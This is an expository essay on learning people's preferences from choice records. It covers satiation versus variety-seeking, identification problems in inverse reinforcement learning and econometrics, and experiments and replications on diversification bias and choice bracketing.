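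Now suppose both go a week without yoghurt just after eating A. Maya's liking for A is back at 10, so she chooses it again. Tom would get 8 from A and 9 from B, so he switches (assuming he remembers what he had last). If the week off had come just after B, both would have chosen A, and we couldn't have used their choices to tell satiation from novelty-seeking.

The table adds two more tests. A is a strawberry yoghurt, and C is a strawberry yoghurt from another brand. Each of them knows and likes C exactly as much as A. Maya tires of the strawberry flavour, not the brand.

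| Situation | Maya (satiates) | Tom (likes change) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice a day after A | B | B |
| Choice a day after B | A | A |
| Choice a week after A | A | B |
| Choice a week after B | A | A |
| Choice between A and C, a day after A | No preference | C |
| Enjoyment of A, a day after A | 7 | 8 |
| Enjoyment of A, a week after A | 10 | 8 |

With a weekly delivery, Maya does best with A alone and Tom does best with alternation, so mistaking one for the other loses a point per pot.

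Real choices are noisy, and the noise would let a long daily record distinguish Tom from Maya. Under the logit rule, both pick A 27% of the time on the day after A, but on the day after B Tom picks it 73% of the time and Maya 99%. The record would not distinguish Maya from a switcher who has her base likings, never tires of anything and gains 3 points from switching. For both of them, A is worth 1 point less than B on the day after A and 5 points more on the day after B. The daily record therefore shows a gap of 2 in base liking and an effect of 3 from the last choice, but not whether the old item got worse or the new one got better. When the next choice comes a week after A, Maya picks A 88% of the time and the switcher 27%. Three such weeks in which the person picks A every time would favour satiation by about 35 to 1.

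### Why more daily data do not help

Economists and machine-learning researchers call this the identification problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how both fields deal with it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function (how much they value each action in each situation) from a sequence of their actions. Dynamic discrete choice is the econometric counterpart. In both, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One trivial solution is to use the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. This fits any record perfectly because it only restates the record, but its predictions can fail when the environment changes.

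A common remedy is to fix the value of one option in advance, for example by setting the payoff from buying nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but predict badly. A better remedy, when possible, is to observe the same person in two environments. They cite a proof that this determines the rewards, up to a constant, if the two environments have sufficiently different transition laws (the rules for how one situation leads to the next). Daily and weekly yoghurts are different enough in Maya's case, because her satiation lasts overnight but not for a week. However, this kind of proof assumes the transition laws are known. If the learner also has to estimate how fast Maya recovers, it will probably need gaps of several lengths between yoghurts.

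Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, and these don't require this extra evidence. If Maya's deliveries stay daily and the menu doesn't change, an assistant would recommend alternation under either the satiation model or the switching model, so it doesn't need to find out which is right.

When the answer does matter, a learner can look for the most informative conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the one expected to add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer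 demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A yoghurt learner that followed the same idea would test a week's gap after A, because it would learn very little from a gap after B.

Their examples, though, are cases such as a robotics laboratory, where changing the friction of an object is easier than getting a skilled demonstration. Observing Maya's yoghurt choices is easier than changing her environment, because she makes a choice every morning anyway, while changing her environment means making her go without.

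### What each kind of evidence costs

The easiest evidence to get is the variation in time between choices already in the record. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) distinguishes last-choice dependence, where only the previous choice matters (as with Tom), from duration dependence, where elapsed time matters (as with Maya). If a person becomes more likely to choose A the longer it has been since they last chose it, simple novelty-seeking cannot explain the pattern.

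But people often decide when to come back. Someone who returns to A after three weeks may have waited until they wanted it again, so the gap partly depends on how quickly their satiation faded. Stocks at home also produce duration dependence, as the 2022 paper notes, because a household with a full fridge has no need to buy. The learner therefore needs to know when people ate the food rather than when they bought it, and that usually means asking them.

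If the system sets the length of a gap at random, the person's cravings cannot have determined it. But Maya loses 54 points over six mornings without yoghurt if she eats nothing instead, or 12 if she has a substitute worth 7 points each morning. Knowing the answer gains her at most 1 point per weekly delivery, so even with the substitute she needs at least 12 weeks to recover the loss, and one noisy choice may not settle the question. An ordinary holiday can provide the same gap without any added loss, as long as the person eats no yoghurt while away.

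Changing the menu is less of an imposition. On the day after A, the system can remove B and offer only A or C. Maya is tired of strawberry, so she has no reason to prefer C to A, while Tom picks C for the change. If a person reliably picks C, satiation on flavour can't be the whole explanation, though someone who tires of a brand would pick C too. C also has to be familiar, or curiosity could explain the choice. The person has to choose one breakfast from a menu without B.

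Asking people directly, "If you hadn't had yoghurt for a week, which would you want?" is faster still, taking a few seconds instead of a week. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) points out that asking people for their probability of choosing each option can reduce the number of repeated choices researchers need to observe. Researchers can then check these probabilities against a short run of real choices. This check is important because people can mispredict how their liking will change, as the yoghurt study in Redden's review showed.

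Ratings taken during consumption don't rely on a forecast. If Maya's rating for A falls from 10 to 7 on a second consecutive day and returns to 10 after a week, her enjoyment has changed, and neither hedging nor a lack of stock can explain the ratings. Comparisons should stay within one person because people use rating scales differently. Ratings may miss part of what Tom gets from switching if he enjoys choosing something different rather than eating it. People who have to rate every breakfast will probably stop doing so.

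### A field test with comics

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the rebounding-bandit model, collected ratings of this kind in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023). They tested whether enjoyment stays fixed, as ordinary bandit algorithms assume. Crowdworkers each read 50 comics from five series and rated every comic from 1 to 9 straight after reading it. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. Most read comics that they or an algorithm had picked, but 78 read the same 50 comics in one of two fixed orders. Forty cycled through the five series, while 38 read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. If enjoyment were fixed, each series should have earned about the same average rating in both orders.

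When people cycled through the five series, three scored higher: the liberal political series by 0.57 points, the conservative one by 0.45 and the family one by 0.29. The differences for the gag and office series were 0.13 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. Sessions took less than half an hour, so enjoyment seems to depend on recent consumption even over short periods.

These averages hide opposite results for light and daily readers. Light readers rated every series higher in the cycling order, by 0.55 to 1.47 points, whereas people who read comics daily rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring their interests, or that the two groups satiate at different rates.

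Both explanations are plausible, but each comparison involved only 16 to 23 people per order. Ratings could also have shifted in the same direction across all five series because one group happened to contain more generous raters. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because the researchers resampled individual ratings as if each had come from a different person. However, among light readers, the difference between the orders grew during the session, which favours a real effect because generous rating alone would not produce that growth.

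But the experiment cannot distinguish Maya's satiation from Tom's novelty-seeking, because cycling gives each series a rest and also makes every comic a change from the one before. Leaving a day between comics in the blocked order would help separate them, since Maya's ratings would recover while Tom would still be reading the same series.

The follow-up survey also shows why a learner should ask for ratings promptly. Participants correctly recalled whether they had read a particular comic about 90% of the time, but whether they had rated it 5 or higher only about 70% of the time. The second figure fell to 58% among those who had read in blocks, where random guessing would score 50%. Overall verdicts on a sequence may measure something different from ratings of individual comics. People who chose their own comics were the most likely to say that the sequence had captured their preferences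 (81%), although two of the algorithms earned slightly higher total ratings.

### Other ways to get the same record

People other than Maya and Tom could also produce an A, B, A, B log. Someone who wants A every day would produce one if the shop ran out of A every other morning. So would two housemates with fixed and opposite tastes who take turns on a shared account, or a person who accepts every recommendation from an app that alternates between A and B.

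Recording the available options along with each choice accounts for stock-outs. IRL researchers call a mistake about the available options choice-set misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) as showing that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic. The app's influence is harder to account for, because it may have based its recommendations on earlier choices, so that the log partly reflects the app's own predictions. Randomly varying some of what it shows would help, though a few recommendations would be worse. For shared accounts, the obvious remedy is to set up separate profiles or ask who is eating.

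Unrecorded consumption can even reverse the apparent preference. Suppose Maya orders one yoghurt a week for Monday morning but also eats A at her mother's house every Sunday. By Monday, A is worth only 7 to her and B is worth 8, so she orders B every week. From her orders, she appears to prefer B consistently, although she likes A more by two points. Asking "Have you had any yoghurt since your last order?" would solve the problem here. A full food diary would cover more cases, but it is tedious and reveals a lot of private information to the system.

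Differences between people can also look like effects of past choices. Suppose half of a service's users prefer A by 2 points, the other half prefer B by 2, and everyone loses 1 point of liking for whatever they had yesterday. Each user is then less likely to pick an item if they had it the day before. Yet under the logit rule, 58% of the choices in the pooled data repeat the previous day's, because most people who had A yesterday prefer A. A learner that fits a single model to everyone would infer inertia, even though every user satiates.

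Economists follow the same people over time to separate lasting differences between people from the effects of past choices. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) explains that both produce persistence, so a snapshot of many people can't easily distinguish them. Even repeated observations leave some doubt about the cause. If a person's tastes were stable and each choice were independent of the last, the order of their choices would carry no information. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* notes that a test can reject this condition without showing whether past choices, lingering moods or changing tastes are responsible.

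The learner also has to decide what to assume about how tastes vary across people. According to *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), the main earlier studies of brand choice used random-effects models, which assume a particular distribution of tastes. Fixed-effects models leave the distribution open, so they don't depend on that assumption being right. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that models that ignore the effect of past choices tend to confuse habit with low price sensitivity. A shopping assistant using such a model might conclude that someone who buys the same coffee out of habit doesn't mind paying more for it.

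### Personas written by a language model

Similar errors appear in large recommender systems. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups the videos a person has watched on a commercial platform with billions of users. A language model then writes a short description of the interest behind each group and suggests related topics to explore.

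The team surveyed thousands of users in the United States. Each participant saw three videos from one group in their watch history, and those who remembered watching them rated the model's label. More than 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more on the topic. So at least 9% thought the label fit but weren't keen to see more. They may have been satiated, or may never have cared much about the topic.

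Wang and colleagues classify most of the complaints as missing main interests, inferring interests from sporadic activity, listing outdated interests or repeating labels, but they don't report how common each type is. Inferring interests from sporadic activity confuses a passing need with a lasting taste, as when someone watches five videos about mending a boiler and then sees boilers listed as an interest. An outdated interest might be a taste that has gone for good, or one the person is only taking a break from. When preparing the training data, the team removed groups with few videos. This probably reduces errors from sporadic activity, but it could also remove things a person loves but watches only once a year.

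In a live test lasting over 30 days, the system randomly selected one existing interest and one new topic for each request, partly to offset the platform's strong bias towards recent activity and to bring back dormant interests. Random selection could also provide good evidence about recovery from satiation, because it brings topics back at intervals that don't depend on the user's cravings, but the published results concern engagement. Watch time rose by 0.04%, and users shown a video were 13.6% more likely to watch it if it came from a new topic than from an existing interest. That comparison may overstate the appetite for novelty, since videos from new topics got 41% fewer impressions and the ranking model may have selected only the most promising ones.

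### When the learner assumes the wrong kind of chooser

Even with a complete record, a learner can be wrong about how people turn their tastes into choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that considers several kinds of chooser at once. In its examples, someone walks across a grid to eat at a donut shop or a vegetarian cafe. This person may have false beliefs about which places are open, or give in to temptation when a donut is close. The learner infers from the route which combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases could explain it.

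In one test, the person ate donuts on two occasions out of three. The learner still gave a 0.59 probability that they preferred the cafe, because on the other occasion they had taken a longer route to the cafe that avoided the donut shop. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the learner, since 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split and they were guessing too. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

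The person ate donuts, then a cafe meal, then donuts again. Satiation would produce the same order, and the learner had no term for it. The detour is the main evidence against satiation, because someone who was merely tired of donuts could have walked straight past the shop. In a related experiment, 120 people rated temptation a better explanation than a wish for variety. Shopping logs rarely contain anything like the detour, so satiation would be much harder to rule out from a log alone.

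Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a learner's model of the chooser can be before its conclusions fail. If the learner assumes perfect choices, any error in that model can make them fail. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices, IRL's version of the logit rule, can still find the best course of action if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. It therefore doesn't need to know the exact form of the noise. This result helps less if the learner ignores satiation, because it then treats different situations as the same one. For example, Maya chooses A more often than B overall, but choosing A every day is not her best plan.

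Either learner can get the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong transition law or discount rate (how much less a person values future enjoyment than present enjoyment). Suppose someone likes A at 8.5 and B at 8, enjoys a food 3 points less the day after eating it, like Maya, and knows that only A will be available tomorrow. Eating A on both days gives 8.5 + 5.5 = 14, while eating B today and A tomorrow gives 8 + 8.5 = 16.5, so they choose B. A learner that assumes they ignore tomorrow will conclude that they like B more.

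Skalse and Abate (2024) measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the learned reward ranks every course of action correctly. They prove that if the discount rate or the transition law is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging.

These are worst-case results, and the scale ignores how much a wrong choice matters to the person. Someone who prefers A by 0.02 points chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.02 points chooses A 49.5% of the time. The scale puts these two people as far apart as possible, but giving either of them the wrong yoghurt would hardly matter. Skalse and Abate also note that a learner may avoid some of the worst cases by considering a narrower set of reward functions. A satiation model with a few parameters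 narrows the set, but this helps only if the person's true preferences fit the model.

They suggest combining IRL with other kinds of data, citing a proof that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's rewards and their way of choosing from a single set of data. A learner that is unsure whether it is dealing with Maya or Tom may therefore need ratings and direct questions.

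*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) addresses people whose foresight varies with their situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. Someone who buys a new yoghurt three times and then stops may have tired of it or learned that they dislike it. If they turn down another pot a month later, satiation becomes the less likely explanation.

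## Do people choose more variety in advance than they want later?

Maya and Tom choose each yoghurt just before eating it. Many shoppers instead buy food once a week and eat it over several days, so purchase records often consist of advance choices. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, argued that people choose more variety when they buy several items in advance than when they buy one at a time. In one experiment, people chose three snacks to eat on three set days. Among those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

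*Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) repeated the experiment with extra conditions and gave the gap its name. Calling it a bias implies that the extra variety is an error, but the gap alone doesn't show that. Either way, the gap is a problem for preference learning, because the same person will seem to have different tastes depending on when they choose.

### Bigger baskets of yoghurt

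Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, looked for the same pattern in supermarket scanner data. When people bought more yoghurts on one trip, they were more likely to choose flavours they did not usually buy. Read and Loewenstein add that this held within the same family, and that large purchases often contained flavours the family never bought separately.

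The shoppers were also more likely to stick to their regular brands when they bought more pots. In a laboratory experiment, this effect came from the combination of quantity and display. Supermarkets shelve yoghurt by brand, so presumably a shopper who wants six pots finds it easier to take six flavours from one shelf than to walk along the aisle. Larger purchases therefore had more variety in flavour and less in brand, and a learner that gave each basket a single variety score could miss both changes.

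Purchase records leave several other explanations open. An unusual flavour in a family's basket may be for a visiting grandchild. Guo used only single-person households in a study of scanner data from 1986 to 1988 to rule out such explanations, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Even then, the data show when someone bought the pots but not when they ate them. *Modeling Consumer Demand for Variety* describes earlier models that handle this by assuming a basket is bought for several unseen occasions, with one variety eaten on each. A person who eats three pots in one evening has a good reason to mix flavours, but their receipt looks the same as that of someone who eats one a week.

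Larger baskets are also more likely to contain an unusual flavour by chance. If each pot has a 10% chance of being an unusual flavour, 47% of six-pot baskets will contain at least one, compared with 10% of single-pot purchases. A learner should therefore compare the share of pots that are unusual, not the share of baskets that contain one.

### Three weeks of snacks

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides when people eat. Read and Loewenstein's first experiment involved 378 students in 16 economics and history classes that met once a week. Each student received one snack a week for three weeks, chosen from six options that included Snickers bars, Oreos, tortilla chips and peanuts. Each class followed one of seven procedures. The analysis covered 339 students.

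| Procedure | Chose three different snacks | Mean number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Chose each week | 3 of 41 | 1.61 |
| Chose each week, with reminders of earlier choices | 8 of 50 | 1.66 |
| Chose each week, after predicting their choices | 15 of 48 | 1.94 |
| Chose in advance | 25 of 56 | 2.27 |
| Chose in advance, after tasting every snack | 22 of 48 | 2.29 |
| Chose in advance, expecting to taste every snack straight afterwards | 15 of 44 | 2.14 |
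| Chose in advance, after imagining getting all three at once | 27 of 52 | 2.35 |

In the two standard groups, students who chose in advance picked 2.27 kinds of snack on average, and those who chose each week picked 1.61. This confirms Simonson's result, though the gap is smaller. The share choosing three different snacks differed by 37 percentage points here and by 55 in Simonson's experiment.

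The other groups tested possible reasons for the gap. If people mix snacks because they don't know which they will like, tasting them all first should reduce variety, but it didn't. If they mix snacks to learn about them, promising them samples should also reduce variety. The group promised samples chose slightly less variety on average, but the four advance groups did not differ reliably. The tasting result is limited evidence against the first explanation, because someone who tastes a Snickers today still can't know what they will feel like eating in two weeks.

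People who choose week by week might also want variety but forget what they had before. Read and Loewenstein told one group of students at the start that they would make three choices, and recorded all three on the same form so that the students could see their earlier picks. This barely changed how much variety they chose. Read and Loewenstein also tested Simonson's suggestion that mixing simplifies the decision. In two side experiments, people chose several snacks faster when the snacks all had to be identical than when they could mix them, so mixing does not seem to be quicker.

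Students in the prediction group chose their first snack and then said what they would choose in the next two weeks. They predicted 1.90 kinds of snack on average, fewer than advance choosers picked but more than the other weekly choosers did, so people seem partly aware of the gap. They later chose 1.94 kinds, although nobody reminded them of their predictions. Read and Loewenstein think the predictions served as a plan. If so, an assistant that asks "What will you want next Monday?" may change what the person chooses on Monday.

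### Second thoughts

In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked people who had chosen their snacks in advance whether they would now prefer a different one. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of these wanted less variety. The average number of different snacks fell from 2.09 to 1.8. Read and Loewenstein point out that random swaps among six snacks would have tended to add variety.

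This is the most direct evidence that people plan more variety than they later want, but the effect is modest. More than half of the 84 wanted no change, and the fall of 0.29 kinds is less than half of the 0.66 gap between the standard groups. The 84 were also a minority of the 200 advance choosers and had planned less variety than the 200 as a whole, so they may not be typical. The swaps were hypothetical, because everyone still received the planned snack. Read and Loewenstein argue that this makes the result conservative, since people had little reason to admit that their plan was wrong. That is plausible, but it is also easy to ask for a swap that has no consequences.

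Among people who picked two kinds of snack, 65.3% of advance choosers put the odd one in the middle (A, B, A), compared with 27.8% of weekly choosers, excluding the prediction group. If last week's snack has no effect on this week's choice, the odd one should land in the middle a third of the time. The weekly choices therefore show no sign of satiation lasting a week, although the 27.8% comes from only 36 people. The advance choosers planned as if satiation would last. They may have expected it to, or just followed a rule of thumb, such as not planning the same snack twice in a row.

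Read and Loewenstein assigned whole classes to procedures, with only two or three classes in each, so a class that happened to like variety could distort a group's average. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because all four advance groups had higher averages than all three weekly groups. If the procedures made no difference, that would happen by chance only one time in 35.

A bias shared by all the advance groups would be harder to rule out. The experimenter displayed the snacks only in the first session, when advance choosers made all their choices and weekly choosers made just one. Seeing six snacks on a desk may encourage people to try more of them. The analysis also left out weekly choosers who missed a class but kept advance choosers who did.

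### Does a week feel like a day?

Read and Loewenstein attribute part of the gap to time contraction, meaning that people treat long intervals between servings as if they were short and so expect too much satiation. They model this by multiplying the interval by a factor between 0 and 1. People plan as if they will eat everything at once when the factor is 0, and they judge the interval correctly when it is 1.

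This could produce the A, B, A order. Say yoghurts A and B are worth 10 and 8, with the earlier loss of 3 points the day after eating one, halving each day after that. With a week between pots, A is the better choice every time. But if the factor is 0.2, seven days feel like 1.4, so the person expects A to be down 2.3 points in the second week, to 7.7, and plans B instead. By the third week, they expect to have nearly recovered from the first pot of A, so they plan A again.

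The first direct test of time contraction did not support it. One group in the snack experiment imagined getting all three snacks at once before choosing snacks for three separate weeks. Read and Loewenstein expected the contrast to draw attention to the week-long gaps and reduce variety, but this group chose more variety on average than any other. The researchers later suggested that students had started from their answers to the imaginary question, which averaged 2.6 kinds of snack, and had not adjusted far enough. Students did choose less variety for separate weeks than for snacks they would get together, so they took some account of the interval.

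In Experiment 2, which used a milder contrast, 122 graduate students planned imaginary snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who planned the days first chose an average of 2.32 kinds for the days and 1.90 for the weeks. Those who planned the weeks first chose 2.17 kinds for the weeks and 2.22 for the days. In the first plan each group made, students chose almost as much variety for snacks a week apart as for snacks a day apart. Only those who had already planned the days reduced the variety for the weeks.

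Students who planned the weeks first hardly added any variety when they then planned the days. This is evidence against the explanation that students changed their answers because a second question, with the new interval in bold type, seemed to call for a different answer.

Experiment 3 tried this with real weekly snacks and 61 undergraduates. Students who first made imaginary daily choices picked an average of 2.00 kinds of snack for the weeks, compared with 2.29 for students who made only the weekly choices. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance (p < 0.15). The first group chose less variety for the weeks than for the days, but that compares real choices with imaginary ones.

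A similar test involved two imaginary weekend trips, one to see friends and one to see a disliked aunt. When the trips were six months apart, 75% of people who answered this question before any other wanted to visit the aunt first. The figure was only 39% among people who had already answered the same question about trips a week apart. Time contraction therefore has decent support from imaginary choices but only weak support from real ones.

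### Two houses on Halloween

Read and Loewenstein's other explanation is choice bracketing, where people treat choices differently depending on whether they are presented together or separately. When people choose a single snack, their favourite seems the right choice, but three snacks on one form look like a set, so a mixture seems better.

To test this without long intervals, the researchers gave sweets to 38 trick-or-treaters at two neighbouring houses on Halloween in 1993. The children chose between two similar chocolate bars, Three Musketeers and Milky Way. Thirteen children chose two bars at one house, and all 13 took one of each. The other 25 chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, and 12 of them took two different bars. Both groups went home with two bars to eat whenever they liked, so differences in satiation or in the timing of consumption can't easily explain the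 result.

The sample is tiny and the assignment was rough. The researchers assigned children to groups by their direction along the street, then swapped the directions after about an hour because too few children were coming from one of them. Still, the difference between 13 out of 13 and 12 out of 25 is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how far the result applies to people with a favourite. Of the children choosing a bar at each house, 48% ended up with two different bars, close to the half expected if they had all chosen at random. None would have if every child had taken a firm favourite each time, so many of them probably didn't mind which bar they got. Presenting the bars together may have little effect on someone who strongly prefers one of them.

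### What the replications cover

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran seven studies from a 1999 review of choice bracketing by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin. Their paper was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data. They recruited 896 Americans online and found support for six of the seven studies. The exception tested whether people accept a bet more readily when they decide on five bets together.

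This is good evidence that presenting choices together can change them, but it provides little evidence about variety in advance choices. Wong and Feldman left out Simonson's snacks, the yoghurt data and Read and Loewenstein's experiments, all of which they classed as field experiments. The studies they ran used imaginary scenarios, including gambles, salary offers and a concert ticket.

The scheduling study comes closest to testing variety over time. Participants scheduled four tasks over two Saturdays: two reading tasks, one pleasant (a novel) and one dull (a driver's manual), and two gardening tasks, one pleasant (planting flowers) and one dull (weeding). Of those who scheduled all four together, 42% gave each Saturday one pleasant task and one dull one, compared with 23% of those who scheduled the reading and gardening separately.

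Wong and Feldman report a very large effect for this study (Cramér's V = 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1), but most of it comes from a difference in how often people put both dull tasks first. Of those who scheduled the tasks separately, 72% did this, compared with 10% of those who scheduled them together. If we count only whether people spread the tasks, V falls to about 0.2.

Even that may not reflect a wish to mix. In the group that scheduled everything together, people put the pleasant task first about 69% of the time. If they had ordered the reading and the gardening independently at that rate, 43% would have spread the tasks, close to the share who did. So the study shows that presentation changes schedules, but is weak evidence that people deliberately diversify.

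In the dessert study, participants imagined a week at a hotel that offered free bread pudding. Those who ordered for the whole week on one page chose pudding on 3.37 days, while those who ordered for the weekdays and the weekend on separate pages chose it on 3.96. (A table in the paper gives 3.66 and 4.15, but the reported effect size of about 0.29 standard deviations fits the lower pair.) The difference was much larger in the original study, at 2.3 puddings versus 4. Ordering on seven separate pages made no further difference. This experiment measures how much of one treat people allow themselves, so its success does not show that people also choose more kinds of treat.

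The closest replication of Simonson's snack experiment is still Read and Loewenstein's from 1995. There does not seem to be a large preregistered one. The basic gap is probably real, since it was large in both sets of classes, but its size among ordinary shoppers is uncertain.

### Menus and ready-made bundles

The layout of a menu can also change how much variety people choose. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call this partition dependence. People tend to spread their choices over whatever groups they see. In one study, students chose from the same snacks listed under either "cookies", "crackers" and "fruits and vegetables", or "cookies and crackers", "fruits" and "vegetables". The headings changed what they chose. The effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences.

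Li and Feldman planned to replicate three of the six studies with a large online sample. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), the plan was approved in June 2022 after reviews by Fox and Leonardo Cohen. Cohen doubted that a close replication would be informative. In one original study, for example, Duke University students divided financial aid among students at Duke, and online participants might not care how that aid is divided.

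No full report of the results seems to have appeared. Wong and Feldman mention that the effects in that project varied and that the smallest was 0.27 standard deviations, but they cite a different paper by Li and Feldman. So the replication may have found at least small effects, but it isn't clear which of the three studies' results it reproduced.

Other evidence on partition dependence is mixed. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, found that visual groupings did not reliably affect what people chose, though they did not dispute that partition dependence exists. A 2025 replication of a related effect on probability judgements had mixed results, with weaker effects than the original, according to FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

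*The Offer Framing Effect* (Mittelman and colleagues, 2014) reported four experiments in which people chose more variety when they picked items one by one than when they picked a ready-made bundle. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* (O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that much of this difference arises because picking one by one gives people more ways to end up with a mixture.

Suppose someone picks three roses one at a time, each either orange or yellow. Six of the eight possible sequences (75%) give a mixed bouquet. A florist who sells ready-made bouquets would display only four, with zero, one, two or three orange roses, and two of those (50%) are mixed. People with no preference who chose at random would therefore get mixed bouquets more often when picking one by one.

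O'Donnell and colleagues tested this by separating the number of routes from the way of choosing. In one study, 755 people divided three five-cent donations between two charities:

| How people chose | Share of routes that lead to a mixture | Share of people who chose a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One donation at a time | 75% | 66.9% |
| From all eight ordered bundles | 75% | 66.7% |
| From the four distinct bundles | 50% | 56.1% |
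| Two donations to one charity, then a third to either | 50% | 53.7% |

The share of people choosing a mixture rose with the number of routes to one, and choosing one by one had no separate effect. But random choice doesn't fully explain this. In a study with jellybeans, the gap between the two ways of choosing was larger among people who liked both flavours equally (10.5 percentage points) than among those who preferred one (7.7). People with no preference also reported slightly more deliberation. In another study, people who saw more routes to a mixture were more likely to think the experimenter expected them to choose one, which explained part of the effect. People may therefore take the menu as a hint about what is normal.

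With bundles of two, picking one by one no longer gives people extra ways to get a mixture, and the original effect reversed. When people chose two soft drinks from Coke and Sprite, 41.8% of those who saw ready-made pairs chose one of each, compared with 22.4% of those who picked the drinks one at a time. After the first pick, fewer people said they liked both drinks equally, which suggests that making it clarified their preferences.

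Mittelman and colleagues had found the opposite with pairs, but their wording may explain that. They asked for "my first choice" and "my second choice", which some people may have read as a request to rank the drinks. O'Donnell and colleagues reproduced the original effect with this wording and reversed it with clearer wording. Pfeifer and Schreiner (2024), in *The offer framing effect*, also found more variety with bundles than with single items. FORRT's atlas entry of the same name lists this as a failure to replicate the 2014 result. So picking one by one does not reliably increase variety, and bundle size and the options on display seem to matter more.

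### What a learner can take from a bundle

A learner trained on bundles can underestimate or overestimate how much a person prefers one item, depending on how the person chose. Suppose Maya orders yoghurts for the next three Mondays at once, and always asks for A, B, A. A learner that uses the logit rule and treats each yoghurt as a separate choice will infer from A's two-thirds share that she prefers A by 0.7 points, when the real gap is 2. A learner that instead fits a satiation model to the delivery dates may conclude that she is still tired of A after a week. That would be a fair estimate of what she expects, or of how she fills in order forms, but a poor estimate of how she will feel on Monday.

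Ready-made bundles can cause the opposite error. Under the logit rule, someone who prefers A to B by 1 point picks A 73% of the time when choosing one item from the pair. If the same person chooses among the four distinct bundles of three, each worth the sum of its items, A fills 83% of the places in the bundles they choose. A learner that treats those places as separate choices will infer a gap of 1.6 points. Modeling each decision as a choice of one bundle out of four avoids this error.

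Besides what a person bought, a learner should therefore record when they chose, which occasions they were choosing for (if they know), and how the menu presented the options. The mixed baskets in the study by Couwenberg and colleagues, for example, were chosen in advance, so they don't show that people would want as much variety when choosing a packet of noodles just before lunch.

Layout seems to influence people with weak preferences the most, and they also lose the least from a mistake. The more serious error is to take a mixed order from someone like Maya, who has a clear favourite, as evidence that she has none.

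Comparing the choices a person makes in advance with those they make on the day would help to detect this. A delivery service could occasionally ask on the day, "Would you rather have something else?", much as Read and Loewenstein did. If Maya says she would rather have A whenever B is delivered, but never says she would rather have B when A is delivered, her orders contain more variety than she wants at breakfast. A real swap would be better evidence than a hypothetical one, though the service would have to carry spare yoghurt.

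## Is the extra variety a mistake?

If Maya orders A, B, A for the next three Mondays and then wants A every time, she may still have had a good reason to order B. To call the extra variety an error, we need evidence that people would have enjoyed a less varied set more and could have known this when they chose.

Choices made in the moment are an imperfect standard too. In *How Variety Alters Experience*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed an experiment in which people picked a song 20 times from a set of three or six. They picked worse songs when the set had six. So even when someone's advance choices match their later ones, both could be mistaken in the same way.

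### Rating the sets

In *Which Is Better*, Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) asked people to evaluate the sets they had chosen. In the first experiment, people chose twice between audio tracks and heard the tracks one after the other. They were more likely to choose a high-variety set if they made both choices at once, but they liked the low-variety sets most.

This comparison has a weakness, because people chose which kind of set to hear. Someone with a firm favourite will pick it twice and enjoy it both times, while someone who finds every track mediocre has little reason to repeat one. Sets that repeat a track would then get higher ratings even if mixing tracks did no harm.

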